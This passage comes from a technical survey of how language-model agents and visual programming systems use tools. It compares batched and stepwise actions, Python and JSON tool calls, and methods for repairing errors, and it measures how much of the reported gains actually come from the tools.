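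| Environment | One action: score | Batch: score | Batch: cost | Batch with checks: score | Batch with checks: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.81 | 83.58 | 57% | 88.56 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 89.37 | 82.56 | 41% | 88.87 | 69% |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks in pictures) | 66.94 | 56.56 | 38% | 67.77 | 71% |

Plain batches cost about half as much but scored five to ten points lower, the opposite of what m&m's found. Here, an unexpected result early in a batch can make the remaining actions useless.

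The version with checks recovers the lost points. For each action, the model also writes what it expects to happen, such as "You move the glass cup to the oven." After the action, software uses embeddings to compare the meaning of this sentence with the actual result. If the two are similar enough, the next action runs. If they aren't, for example because the oven isn't open, the software discards the rest of the batch and the model plans again. For pictures, a vision-language model does the comparison.

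Some actions, such as looking around, have unpredictable results. The software skips the check for these but discards any later actions that would change something, because the model wrote them without the new information. Zhu and colleagues also tried replanning only after the environment reported a failure. This took less computation, but it can miss an action that succeeds and still has an effect that spoils the plan. It scored 3.73 points lower than the full checks on ALFWorld and 5.21 points lower on ScienceWorld.

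Planning ahead can also save time, because independent calls can run in parallel. *KAIJU* (2026) compared ReAct with a planner that writes a dependency graph, using the same tools and surrounding system for both. Complex requests took 28.9 seconds with ReAct and 9.5 seconds with one version of the planner. ReAct was slower partly because it includes all previous results in every new call to the model.

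### Python against JSON in 2024

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether code or JSON works better for tool calls. On the m&m's benchmark, nearly all the models chose tools about equally well in Python and in JSON, but more of the JSON plans ran without errors. A common error in Python was failing to access a tool's output. To get the image from the first tool's result, a program had to use `output0['image']`, while a JSON plan used the placeholder `<node-0>.image`. JSON plans had this kind of error less often because the format is more rigid.

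Wang and colleagues found that code did better than JSON. In CodeAct, the model writes Python, the harness runs it, and the model receives the output or error message before writing more. They expected code to help because models train on large amounts of it and because it can store results, repeat steps and choose between branches.

To test only how familiar models were with each format, they had 17 models write single calls, where loops and variables don't help. Code was the best format for eight models, but GPT-4 Turbo got 82.7% right in JSON and 76.7% in code. They suggest that developers had trained the leading models specifically on JSON calls.

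They then wrote 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually need several calls to several tools, and gave the models up to ten turns for each.

| Model | Python: solved | JSON: solved | Text: solved | Python: turns | JSON: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
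| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Python was the best or joint-best format for 12 of the 17 models. The open models add little evidence, since none solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. The limit of ten turns may also have increased Python's lead, because one Python program can apply a tool to a whole list, while a model using JSON needed an action for each item and could run out of turns.

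The different tasks may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The m&m's plans are sequences of at most three tools with no loops, so using Python could introduce mistakes with little benefit. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that needed the features Python adds.

### Fourteen newer models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the code version, known as programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the tools as Python functions, and the harness runs the whole script. They tested the models on 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4).

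| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% |
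| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did far worse with code because they wrote the two characters `\n` instead of a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. They lower code's average to 77.0%, below JSON's 78.6%. Without them, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

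GPT-5.4-mini doesn't fit Patel and colleagues' description of this as a difference between older and newer models. It came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, a small model that wrote its line breaks correctly. The failures are a narrow formatting problem, and developers should test each model for it before switching that model to code.

With only 309 entries, each score has a margin of error of four to five points, so many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The three additional tests have even fewer entries.

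The test of parallel calls has 32 entries, each requiring 7 to 48 calls at once. Ten models made every call in both formats. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 handled up to 70 JSON calls perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and zero at 100. Code still worked at 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol handled 100 JSON calls without trouble, so the JSON format itself does not explain the failure. Code used fewer tokens than JSON once a request needed more than about 26 calls.

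Another test, with 31 entries, adds irrelevant functions until the model has 128 to choose from. With all 128, JSON averaged 81.3% and code 78.1%. Patel and colleagues emphasise that JSON's average fell by 2.3 points as the list grew while code's rose by 5.5, but code started much lower.

The third test, of chained calls, has a more basic problem. In one of its 52 entries, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then use it as the side of a square. Every function in the benchmark simply returns the arguments it receives. The model's script therefore called the circle function, calculated 2 × π × 7 itself, and put 43.98 into the call to the square function. A model could not calculate a weather forecast or a customer's order number this way. The test measures whether a model can write several correct calls in one script, but not whether it can pass one tool's result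 to another. Even so, code matched or beat JSON for only seven of the 14 models.

### Coding agents with nothing but code

Programming agents usually have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and a way to run commands. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all of these with one tool that runs Python or shell code. They ran two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, three times on each of 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to real software projects from the benchmark SWE-bench. The table compares the single tool with either the agent's normal tools or a command line without editing tools, whichever was cheaper.

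| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computing | Codex | −6.7% (could be chance) | +2.5 points |
| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% (could be chance) | −1.7 points |
| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

Chance could explain each of the changes in success rate. All the agents could already run code with their normal tools, so the comparison tests whether the specialised tools add anything, not whether code works better than JSON in general.

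The costs differ because the agents work differently. On the repairs, Codex often combined several lookups in one script and limited how much text its scripts returned. Claude Code had to write a Python script for each edit instead of using its editing tool, which increased its output by 40%. Much of its extra cost came from failed repairs. On the repairs where all three sets of tools usually succeeded, the single tool cost only 4.1% more. The Codex results are slightly less certain because Yang and colleagues could restrict that agent only through its prompt, though it used its normal editing tool in fewer than 1% of cases.

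### Choosing between them

JSON is usually the better choice for one call or a short fixed sequence. A harness can check the tool and argument names before anything runs, and the model has fewer ways to make a mistake. Code is better for loops, many calls, and results that need filtering before they reach the model. But it needs a sandbox to run in and a model that can write correct programs, as *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) points out.

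A system can plan some calls together and others one at a time within the same task. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to group predictable calls into one block of code. For example, a block can look up the coordinates of two places and calculate the distance between them, returning only the distance because the model doesn't need the coordinates. The model makes a call separately when the result might change the plan, such as a search that could return something unexpected.

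A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.29% with HyperTool, 25.49% with CodeAct and 24.18% with ReAct on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks with real tools for finance, software, maps and web search. The model had special training for HyperTool but none for CodeAct, which gave HyperTool an advantage in that comparison. On tasks that involved managing software repositories, the model still scored lower with HyperTool (21.43%) than with CodeAct (25.00%).

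JSON can also express part of what a program does. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) let a model write several JSON calls in one turn, with references such as `$1.events[0].id` for the ID of the first event that an earlier call found. This resembles HuggingGPT's placeholders, but the model can write more calls after receiving the results. After training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved over 99% of a set of office tasks both this way and with one call per turn. Grouping the calls reduced the number of turns with actions by 41% and the number of calls to the model by 25%. The tasks were of the same kinds it had trained on, and before training it never used the references.

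Kovalenko and Redchych deliberately left out loops and arithmetic. Their calls can do less than Python, but software can work out which calls depend on each other and which are safe to run together. For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or cancelling an order, they require the model to propose the action and wait for the user's approval, however predictable the next step is. The model therefore cannot group the action with the calls that prepare it.

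## Where plans and programs fail, and how they are repaired

The muffin program divides by zero and produces an error message when the detector finds no children, but if the detector misses a muffin, the program calculates `7 // 2` and returns the wrong answer, 3, without an error message.

Mistakes can enter at five points, and most of them give no warning.

| Where the failure arises | Example with the muffins | Does the software report an error? |
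|---|---|---|
| The plan | The program divides the children by the muffins, and `2 // 8` is 0 | No |
| The call | The program calls a module that does not exist | Yes |
| The tool's result | The detector misses a muffin | No |
| The model's reading of the result | The detector returns eight boxes, but the controller writes that there are seven muffins | No |
| A later step that uses a wrong result | The division uses a wrong count | Only if the count of children is zero |

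A wrong plan may use an unsuitable tool, leave out a step or put the steps in the wrong order. Software has trouble detecting these errors because every line can still be valid. In HuggingGPT, for instance, more than 90% of GPT-3.5's plans could run, but only 78% were sensible.

Calls that do not run are the easiest failures to find. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, found runtime errors in 1% to 18% of ViperGPT's programs, depending on the benchmark. When Stanic and colleagues used ViperGPT's functions to find objects from their descriptions, 12.8% of the programs failed to run. The causes included failed detections and results of the wrong type. Adding worked examples and automatically adjusting the detector's threshold cut the failure rate to 4.8%.

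A wrong result from a tool does not always make the final answer wrong. If the detector reports a ninth muffin that isn't there, the program still returns 4, because `8 // 2` and `9 // 2` are both 4.

Misreading a tool's output is mainly a problem for systems that return the output to a language model, as HuggingGPT and most current agents do. In the muffin programs, by contrast, Python takes the counts directly from the lists. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, describes an agent that sometimes got a correct result from a tool and then misinterpreted it in the final answer.

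Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found many failures at this last stage. They had 19 models do long jobs through simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. In 169 of 219 failed runs on chains of 20 subtasks (77%), the agent did the work correctly but then gave a wrong value, left out a field or never submitted the answer properly. Two of the nine simulated environments produced 167 of those 169 runs, so 77% is not a general rate.

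By default, a harness should trust neither generated code, which can do things the user never asked for, nor text that a tool fetches from outside, which can contain false claims or instructions aimed at the model.

### How errors compound

Suppose the plan for the muffin question is right 95% of the time, the muffin count 90% and the child count 95%, and the Python step is always right. If these errors are independent, the chance that everything is right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

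For N steps that each have the same accuracy p, the product is pᴺ. It falls quickly as tasks get longer.

| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps all right | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to s:

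H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A small improvement in each step can make much longer tasks possible. For an overall success rate of one half, raising the per-step success rate p from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length H from 69 steps to 693.

The formula assumes that each step is equally reliable whatever happened before it, and that a single mistake ruins the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a version that avoids the first assumption:

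S = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

Here S is the chance of completing all N steps without a fatal error, and λₜ is the chance of a fatal error at step t if there has been none before. This version is always correct, but using it requires measuring every λₜ.

The simple formula underestimates success when errors occur together. For example, each step of a ten-step program might always succeed on clear pictures but succeed only 80% of the time on dark ones. If half the pictures are clear, the average accuracy per step is 90%, so the formula predicts that all ten steps will succeed for 35% of the pictures. The true figure is 55%, because all the failures are on dark pictures.

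The APIFlow-Bench results show a gap in the same direction. From the models' success with single subtasks, the formula predicted that they would complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks. Wan, Nourian and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that can do the early subtasks in an environment can usually do the later ones too.

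The formula is too optimistic when one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by the 15th step in more than half of its attempts. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation. The more wrong totals they planted, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

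VisProg and ViperGPT avoid this effect because the language model finishes the program before any tool runs. An agent that works step by step is exposed to it, but can also notice and correct mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of tool-use failures, describes current agents' ability to do so as limited.

### Where VisProg's errors came from

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected the visual rationales of about 100 samples for each of VisProg's four tasks and traced the failures to their sources.

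| Task | Main source of error |
|---|---|
| Questions about one picture (GQA) | Wrong programs, which affected 16% of the samples |
| Statements about two pictures (NLVRv2) | The question-answering module; a better one could improve performance by up to 24% |
| Tagging | List, which gets names from GPT-3 |
| Editing | Select, which matches regions to words |

VisProg got about half of its GQA questions wrong, so incorrect programs probably caused about a third of those errors. The 24% for NLVRv2 is an upper limit, since a better module would still make some mistakes. VisProg later scored 11 to 16 points higher with newer models.

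Later studies disagree about how often faulty programs cause errors. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attributed 58% of errors to faulty program logic, whereas Wan and colleagues (2025) found very few wrong programs. Much of the difference is probably due to the language models they used. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with CodeLlama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, while Wan and colleagues used the much larger and newer DeepSeek-V3.

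A wrong program may barely affect the score if the vision models are weak. *GeoScope* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about very large aerial and satellite pictures. Of 60 counting programs, 33 did not express the question properly. A common fault was to shorten a phrase such as "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right". Yet the system answered 42% of questions correctly when the program was faulty and 41% when it was acceptable. On 90 test questions, 30 from each of three tasks, replacing the generated programs with hand-written ones gave only two more correct answers.

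### Writing a program without the picture

In VisProg and ViperGPT, the language model writes the program from the question alone, so it has to guess which word the detector will recognise, whether the object is in the picture, and how hard it will be to find.

If the muffins are small and partly hidden in a basket, a good program would find the basket, enlarge that area and then count. Nothing in the question indicates that these steps are needed, so the program runs the detector once on the whole picture, which can be a poor way to count these muffins even if its logic is sound.

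A program can include branches for expected problems, like the earlier one that tried "cupcake" after "muffin". One of the prompts in *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes similar advice for when a program cannot find the described object directly. The program should look for a person and check whether that person is wearing or holding the object. If a program missed one muffin and counted seven, neither branch would run, because seven is a plausible count.

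### Tests for the answer

PropTest borrows a practice from software development, which is to write the tests before the program. It uses ViperGPT's functions and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to four tests of what the answer should be like.
2. The tests go into the prompt with the list of functions, and the language model writes the program.
3. The software runs the program and the tests on the picture.
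4. If the program crashes or fails a test, an ordinary vision model takes over. This is BLIP-2 for questions and GLIP for finding objects.

For "What kind of cuisine is this?", the tests require that the answer is text, that it has one or two words, and that a language model accepts it as a type of cuisine. A test for the muffin question might look like this (a constructed example):

```
assert result.isdigit(), "Expected a whole number"
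```

The test would reject "yes" but accept "3". If no children were detected, the program would crash and BLIP-2 would answer instead, but a missed muffin would go unnoticed.

With Llama3-8B as the controller, PropTest raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA from 40.1% to 46.1%. Koo and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see where the gains came from. The RefCOCO+ scores below measure how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one.

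| System | GQA | RefCOCO+ |
|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT, no vision model to take over | 39.1% | 50.2% |
| PropTest, no vision model to take over | 43.8% | 55.8% |
| PropTest, vision model takes over, but tests not run | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Complete PropTest | 46.1% | 58.5% |

Most of PropTest's gain comes from including the tests in the prompt when the language model writes the program. Running them adds less than half a point. The tests probably help by making the model identify the kind of answer needed before it writes code. On GQA, the number of programs that crashed or contained invalid code fell from 411 to 263. But without a vision model to fall back on, PropTest was no better than ViperGPT on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge.

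On GQA, about 8% of the correct answers would fail PropTest's tests, and many wrong answers pass, especially for yes-or-no questions. PropTest also needs an extra language model call for each question.

VDebugger checks the intermediate values as well as the answer. It records each line as the program runs, along with any variables that change. One model, the critic, uses this record to find a faulty line, and another rewrites it. In one example, the question is whether some skiers are wearing jackets of the same colour. The list of colours contains two different values, but the program returns "yes", so the critic identifies the last line as wrong.

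Wu and colleagues trained these models on 47,700 pairs of programs, each made up of a program that gave the right answer and a copy with an error added. With CodeLlama-7B writing the original programs, VDebugger raised accuracy on GQA from 43.1% to 46.3% and the average over six datasets from 51.7% to 53.6%. Two existing debugging methods without this training lowered the average. VDebugger would also have difficulty with the missed muffin, since a result of 3 is consistent with a list of seven muffins.

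### Training the vision models through the program

EVPG, a method Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, is designed to correct the vision models themselves. It keeps the probabilities that VisProg throws away and carries them through to the final answer, as in the earlier question about a plastic laptop or chair.

EVPG does this for the detector as well as for the question-answering model. VisProg crops the picture to the detector's top-ranked box, whereas EVPG considers all the candidate boxes:

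P(answer) = Σₖ P(box k) × P(answer | crop k)

Suppose the detector gives one box a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. The question-answering model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first crop and 0.4 for the second. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the correct final answer is "yes", training can raise this probability by adjusting either model.

EVPG starts training with programs that call a vision model once and gradually adds longer ones, up to four calls. BLIP's final score was 1.4 points higher on GQA and 1.9 points higher on NLVRv2 with this order than with programs of every length at once. Training as a whole helped BLIP most on questions about Open Images, another collection of photographs, where its score rose from 44.9% to 64.9%.

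The method tolerates bad programs during training. When Wan and colleagues deliberately damaged 20% of the training programs, the GQA score fell by only 0.1 points. Damaging half of them lowered it by 1.1 points.

The training also helps the vision models with pictures from another dataset. Training InternVL1.5 through VisProg on GQA raised its Open Images score by 4.1 points, to 44.7%. Training it end to end on complete GQA questions raised its Open Images score by 1.7 points, to 42.7%. Wan and colleagues suggest that small crops and short questions vary less between datasets than whole pictures and long questions do.

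On GQA itself, however, the end-to-end model was still well ahead after training, 64.6% to 58.0%. EVPG also needs many questions with known answers, about 70,000 for GQA, and it does not repair wrong programs.

Training on correct final answers can even teach a model to mislabel objects. For example, if a picture shows a plastic chair and a metal laptop, the answer to "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" is "yes". The formula for "or" rewards a higher probability that either object is plastic, so training pushes the model partly towards calling the laptop plastic.

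The published formulas cover yes-or-no logic and choices based on it, but not counting or division, so they provide no way to use the answer "4" to train the detector that missed a muffin.

### Searching for a better program

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports the objects that score above a threshold. It misses muffins if the threshold is too high and reports muffins that aren't there if it is too low. Ge and colleagues measured this on their crowded pictures, which contain 10 to 100 objects.

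| Detection threshold | Average counting error |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 52.1 objects |
| 0.30 | 48.2 objects |
| 0.20 | 39.3 objects |
| 0.10 | 52.8 objects |

No single threshold works well for every picture. VTOS, their system, therefore searches for a program that adapts to what it finds. Each round has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes three candidate programs.
2. The software runs them on sample pictures with known counts and records the results and errors.
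3. Sonnet writes a separate observer program to analyse where the best candidates went wrong.
4. Sonnet adds the findings to a shared record, which it uses in the next round.

In one search, the first program ran the detector once with a threshold of 0.10. An observer program found that duplicate boxes were inflating the counts, so the next version combined two thresholds and removed boxes that overlapped too much. To address undercounting, a later version cut the picture into four parts and searched each separately if it found fewer than 40 objects.

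Diagnosing failures matters more than the number of attempts. Without observer programs, the average error was 31 objects after five rounds and 32 after 20. With them, it was 21 after ten rounds. These figures come from individual runs and vary somewhat, and the main reported result is 23. ReAct and CodeAct, which used the same language model and worked on one picture at a time, had errors of 46 and 39.

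An average error of 23 is still large for pictures with at most 100 objects. VTOS can combine and adjust its tools, but it can't create a better detector. It also did less well on a second task, marking diseased areas on plants. Its overall score for overlap with the correct areas was 39.4%, compared with 36.6% for an existing pipeline, but the pipeline was slightly better on the larger areas.

The search needs sample pictures with known answers. The counting test used 60 to develop the programs and 20 to choose among them. Collecting these may be worthwhile for a bakery that counts muffins every day, but not for someone with a single photo.

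### Rewriting a tool's output as text

A correct result is of little use if the model cannot interpret it. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* using depth maps, images in which each point's value shows how near it is. They gave GPT-5 Mini several examples and asked it to describe the depth of each part of a new map. Its near-to-far order agreed reasonably well with the true one when the map was divided into a grid of nine cells, but the agreement soon fell almost to zero as the grid became finer.

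One remedy is to convert the tool's output into a short structured text, called a Perception Program, before the model receives it. Despite its name, the text is a description and contains no code to run. Each entry gives an item's identifier, its position on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the tool's reading and sometimes a label. For a depth map, ordinary software divides the picture into a grid and lists the lowest and highest value in each cell. It also compares the average depth of neighbouring cells and records which is in front.

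The models took six types of test from BLINK, a benchmark for visual perception. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | No tool | Raw tool output | Output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, camera movement between views | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, relative depth | 52.42% | 65.05% | 81.45% |
| GPT-5 Mini, missing jigsaw piece | 76.00% | 66.00% | 91.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, camera movement between views | 48.12% | 33.83% | 63.91% |
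| Gemini 2.5 Pro, locating objects | 70.49% | 57.38% | 77.05% |

Raw output sometimes made the models worse than having no tool at all. The text helped in every case shown, without any training.

The gains are partly due to the conversion from pictures to words, which does some of the reasoning and leaves the model much less to work out. For the camera-movement test, the software calculates the average horizontal motion in each part of the picture and writes "left" or "right". For the jigsaw, the raw output is a picture of each piece in place, while the text gives numerical scores for how well the edges match.

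Someone has to write a suitable conversion for each tool. Janjua and colleagues also chose the tool for each test in advance, and used only tests for which an obvious tool exists. The conversion does not correct the tool's mistakes. If the detector misses one of eight muffins, the text will list seven.

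## How much of the gain comes from the tools

A vision-language model might get the muffin question wrong on its own and right with a detector and a calculator. The detector may have supplied a count that the model could not produce. Or the developers may have written a prompt that suits counting questions, or trained the model on thousands of similar pictures while teaching it to call the detector. Any of these could raise a benchmark score, and we can't tell from the score alone which one did.

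The original tests of VisProg and ViperGPT have this problem, as both systems included models that their baselines lacked. Toolformer's results are clearer because Schick and colleagues also tested the finished model with tool calls switched off.

### ViperGPT against its own question-answering model

ViperGPT calls BLIP-2 for simple questions about parts of a picture, but BLIP-2 can also answer a complete question by itself. In 2023, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University compared the two to find out what the rest of ViperGPT adds. They gave Codex the same full list of image functions for every task, whereas Surís and colleagues had adapted the functions and examples to each benchmark.

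With this change, ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1 on GQA, and its 11.1-point lead on OK-VQA became a 3.6-point deficit. Averaged across the two benchmarks, an 8.7-point lead became a 0.8-point deficit. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that ViperGPT's original gains came from choosing functions for each task.

The set-up clearly mattered on OK-VQA, where ViperGPT's score fell from 51.9% to 37.2%, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 8.7 points compare ViperGPT's published scores with a rerun of BLIP-2, which scored below BLIP-2's published results. Against those published results, ViperGPT's lead was 4.7 points. The Brown group also could not rerun the task-specific versions, because Surís and colleagues had not released those prompts, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the fall.

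Khandelwal and colleagues then removed parts of ViperGPT and tested it on more benchmarks, including VQAv2, a broad set of questions about photographs, and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. A version of GPT-3 judged the written answers, since exact matching would reject "riding a horse" when the listed answer is "horseback riding". The scores are percentages.

| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
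|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 (better of two prompts) | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| Follow-up questions in plain language | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

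With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its average score on the four tests with written answers. Its programs often passed the whole question to BLIP-2 in one step, so this version is close to BLIP-2 with some code around it. BLIP-2 with no program scored higher on all four tests.

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84% of its average score when the judge graded the answers. Khandelwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the other modules can fill in for BLIP-2. Under the datasets' own scoring, which compares the wording, ViperGPT kept only about half of its average score, and its OK-VQA score fell from 37.2% to 7.7%. Khandelwal and colleagues found the judge right in 93% of the cases where the two scoring methods disagreed, but that check did not include the version without BLIP-2.

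ViperGPT's one large lead over BLIP-2, on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, probably does not come from its programs. BLIP-2 did slightly better when both systems wrote their own answers. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-3 matched ViperGPT's answer to the closest option, while BLIP-2 rated the options itself and did little better than guessing.

The system in the last row uses plain language instead of a program. A version of GPT-3 asks a follow-up question, BLIP-2 answers it from the picture, and GPT-3 either asks another or gives the final answer. On GQA, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA with written answers, this system scored 92% as high as the version of ViperGPT that used only BLIP-2. On the two multiple-choice tests, it scored 4 and 17 points higher.

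Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that splitting up a question does not require code, but their comparison changes more than the format. The plain-language system works step by step, while Codex writes the whole program first. GPT-3 also gives the final answer, which probably helps with science questions that need knowledge BLIP-2 lacks.

ViperGPT's programs also failed more often on tasks unlike those it was designed for. Runtime errors stopped 1% to 2% of programs on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, and 4% on A-OKVQA with written answers. On the multiple-choice tests, they stopped 12% on A-OKVQA and 18% on ScienceQA, where another 1% and 3%, respectively, were not valid Python. Worked examples did not solve the problem. In the version with only BLIP-2, three examples from each dataset raised scores by about two points on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA but lowered the A-OKVQA score from 57.8% to 47.2%.

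### The same agent with its tools switched off

Newer agents decide during their reasoning whether to run code on a picture. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two open agents of this kind, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write Python to edit pictures and do calculations. The researchers ran each agent normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only model on data from the same sources as DeepEyesV2's, but without tool calls.

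Across 15 benchmarks, the tools made no consistent difference. On V*, which tests small details in large photographs, DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% with tools and 80.6% without, while the text-only model scored 83.2%. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score on charts (ChartQA) from 83.3% to 88.1%, but lowered it on one set of math problems (WeMath) from 43.1% to 37.8%.

Two similar totals can come from different sets of solved questions, so Guo and colleagues looked at the questions that each agent got right with tools. The same agent without tools or the text-only model also solved 93% of these questions for DeepEyesV2 and 96% for Thyme. These figures somewhat overstate the overlap, because a question counts if either of the two gets it right.

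They also compared each agent with its tool-free version on just the questions for which it had called a tool.

| Agent | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Right only with tools | Right only without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Most tool calls were on questions the agent could already answer, and the calls introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Thyme's calls on math and logic problems are an exception. It used tools on only 123 of these problems, and the tools changed 22.0% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. When Thyme calls tools this rarely, it may be selecting problems where they help, though 123 is a small sample.

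In another test, Guo and colleagues left DeepEyesV2's code in the conversation but blanked out the code's output. The model's score on V* rose slightly, from 82.2% to 83.8%, so the outputs had contributed nothing measurable on that benchmark. Its score on the math problems of MathVerse fell from 52.2% to 48.0%, so the outputs had helped there.

### Gain and harm

Whether a model gets a question right can vary from one attempt to the next. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, therefore had agents answer each question five times without tools. They classed a question as easy if at least four answers were right and as hard if at most one was. The agents then answered five more times with tools available, and two numbers summarised the effect:

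Tool-Gain = right answers that used tools on hard questions / all answers

Tool-Harm = wrong answers that used tools on easy questions / all answers

The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in percent. Metis is another open agent, and Beacon is the one Wang and colleagues trained.

| Agent | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Tool use on easy questions | Tool use on hard questions | Tool-Gain | Tool-Harm |
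|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 46.9 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| CodeV | 46.9 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Metis | 52.7 | 52.2 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Beacon | 51.6 | 53.5 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

None of the four earlier agents gained even one point from its tools, and Thyme and CodeV used them more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Beacon gained 1.96 points. During its reinforcement learning, a correct answer that used code earned the full reward only if every attempt without code had failed. Otherwise, it earned a quarter of the reward. Beacon still used tools on 77% of the easy questions.

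Beacon's starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 49.75% on the same five benchmarks. Training raised this to 51.57% without tools, and adding the tools raised it to 53.53%, so only about half of the improvement came from the tools.

Tool-Gain and Tool-Harm both overstate the tools' effect. A model that gets a hard question right one time in five can miss it without tools, then get it right by chance after a useless call, and this counts as a gain. The difference in accuracy with and without tools does not have this flaw.

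### The tool-use tax

Calling a tool can make an answer worse even if the tool works perfectly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They separate the effect of tools on accuracy into parts, which in simplified form are:

net effect = gain from the tools' results − cost of the prompt format − cost of the calling procedure

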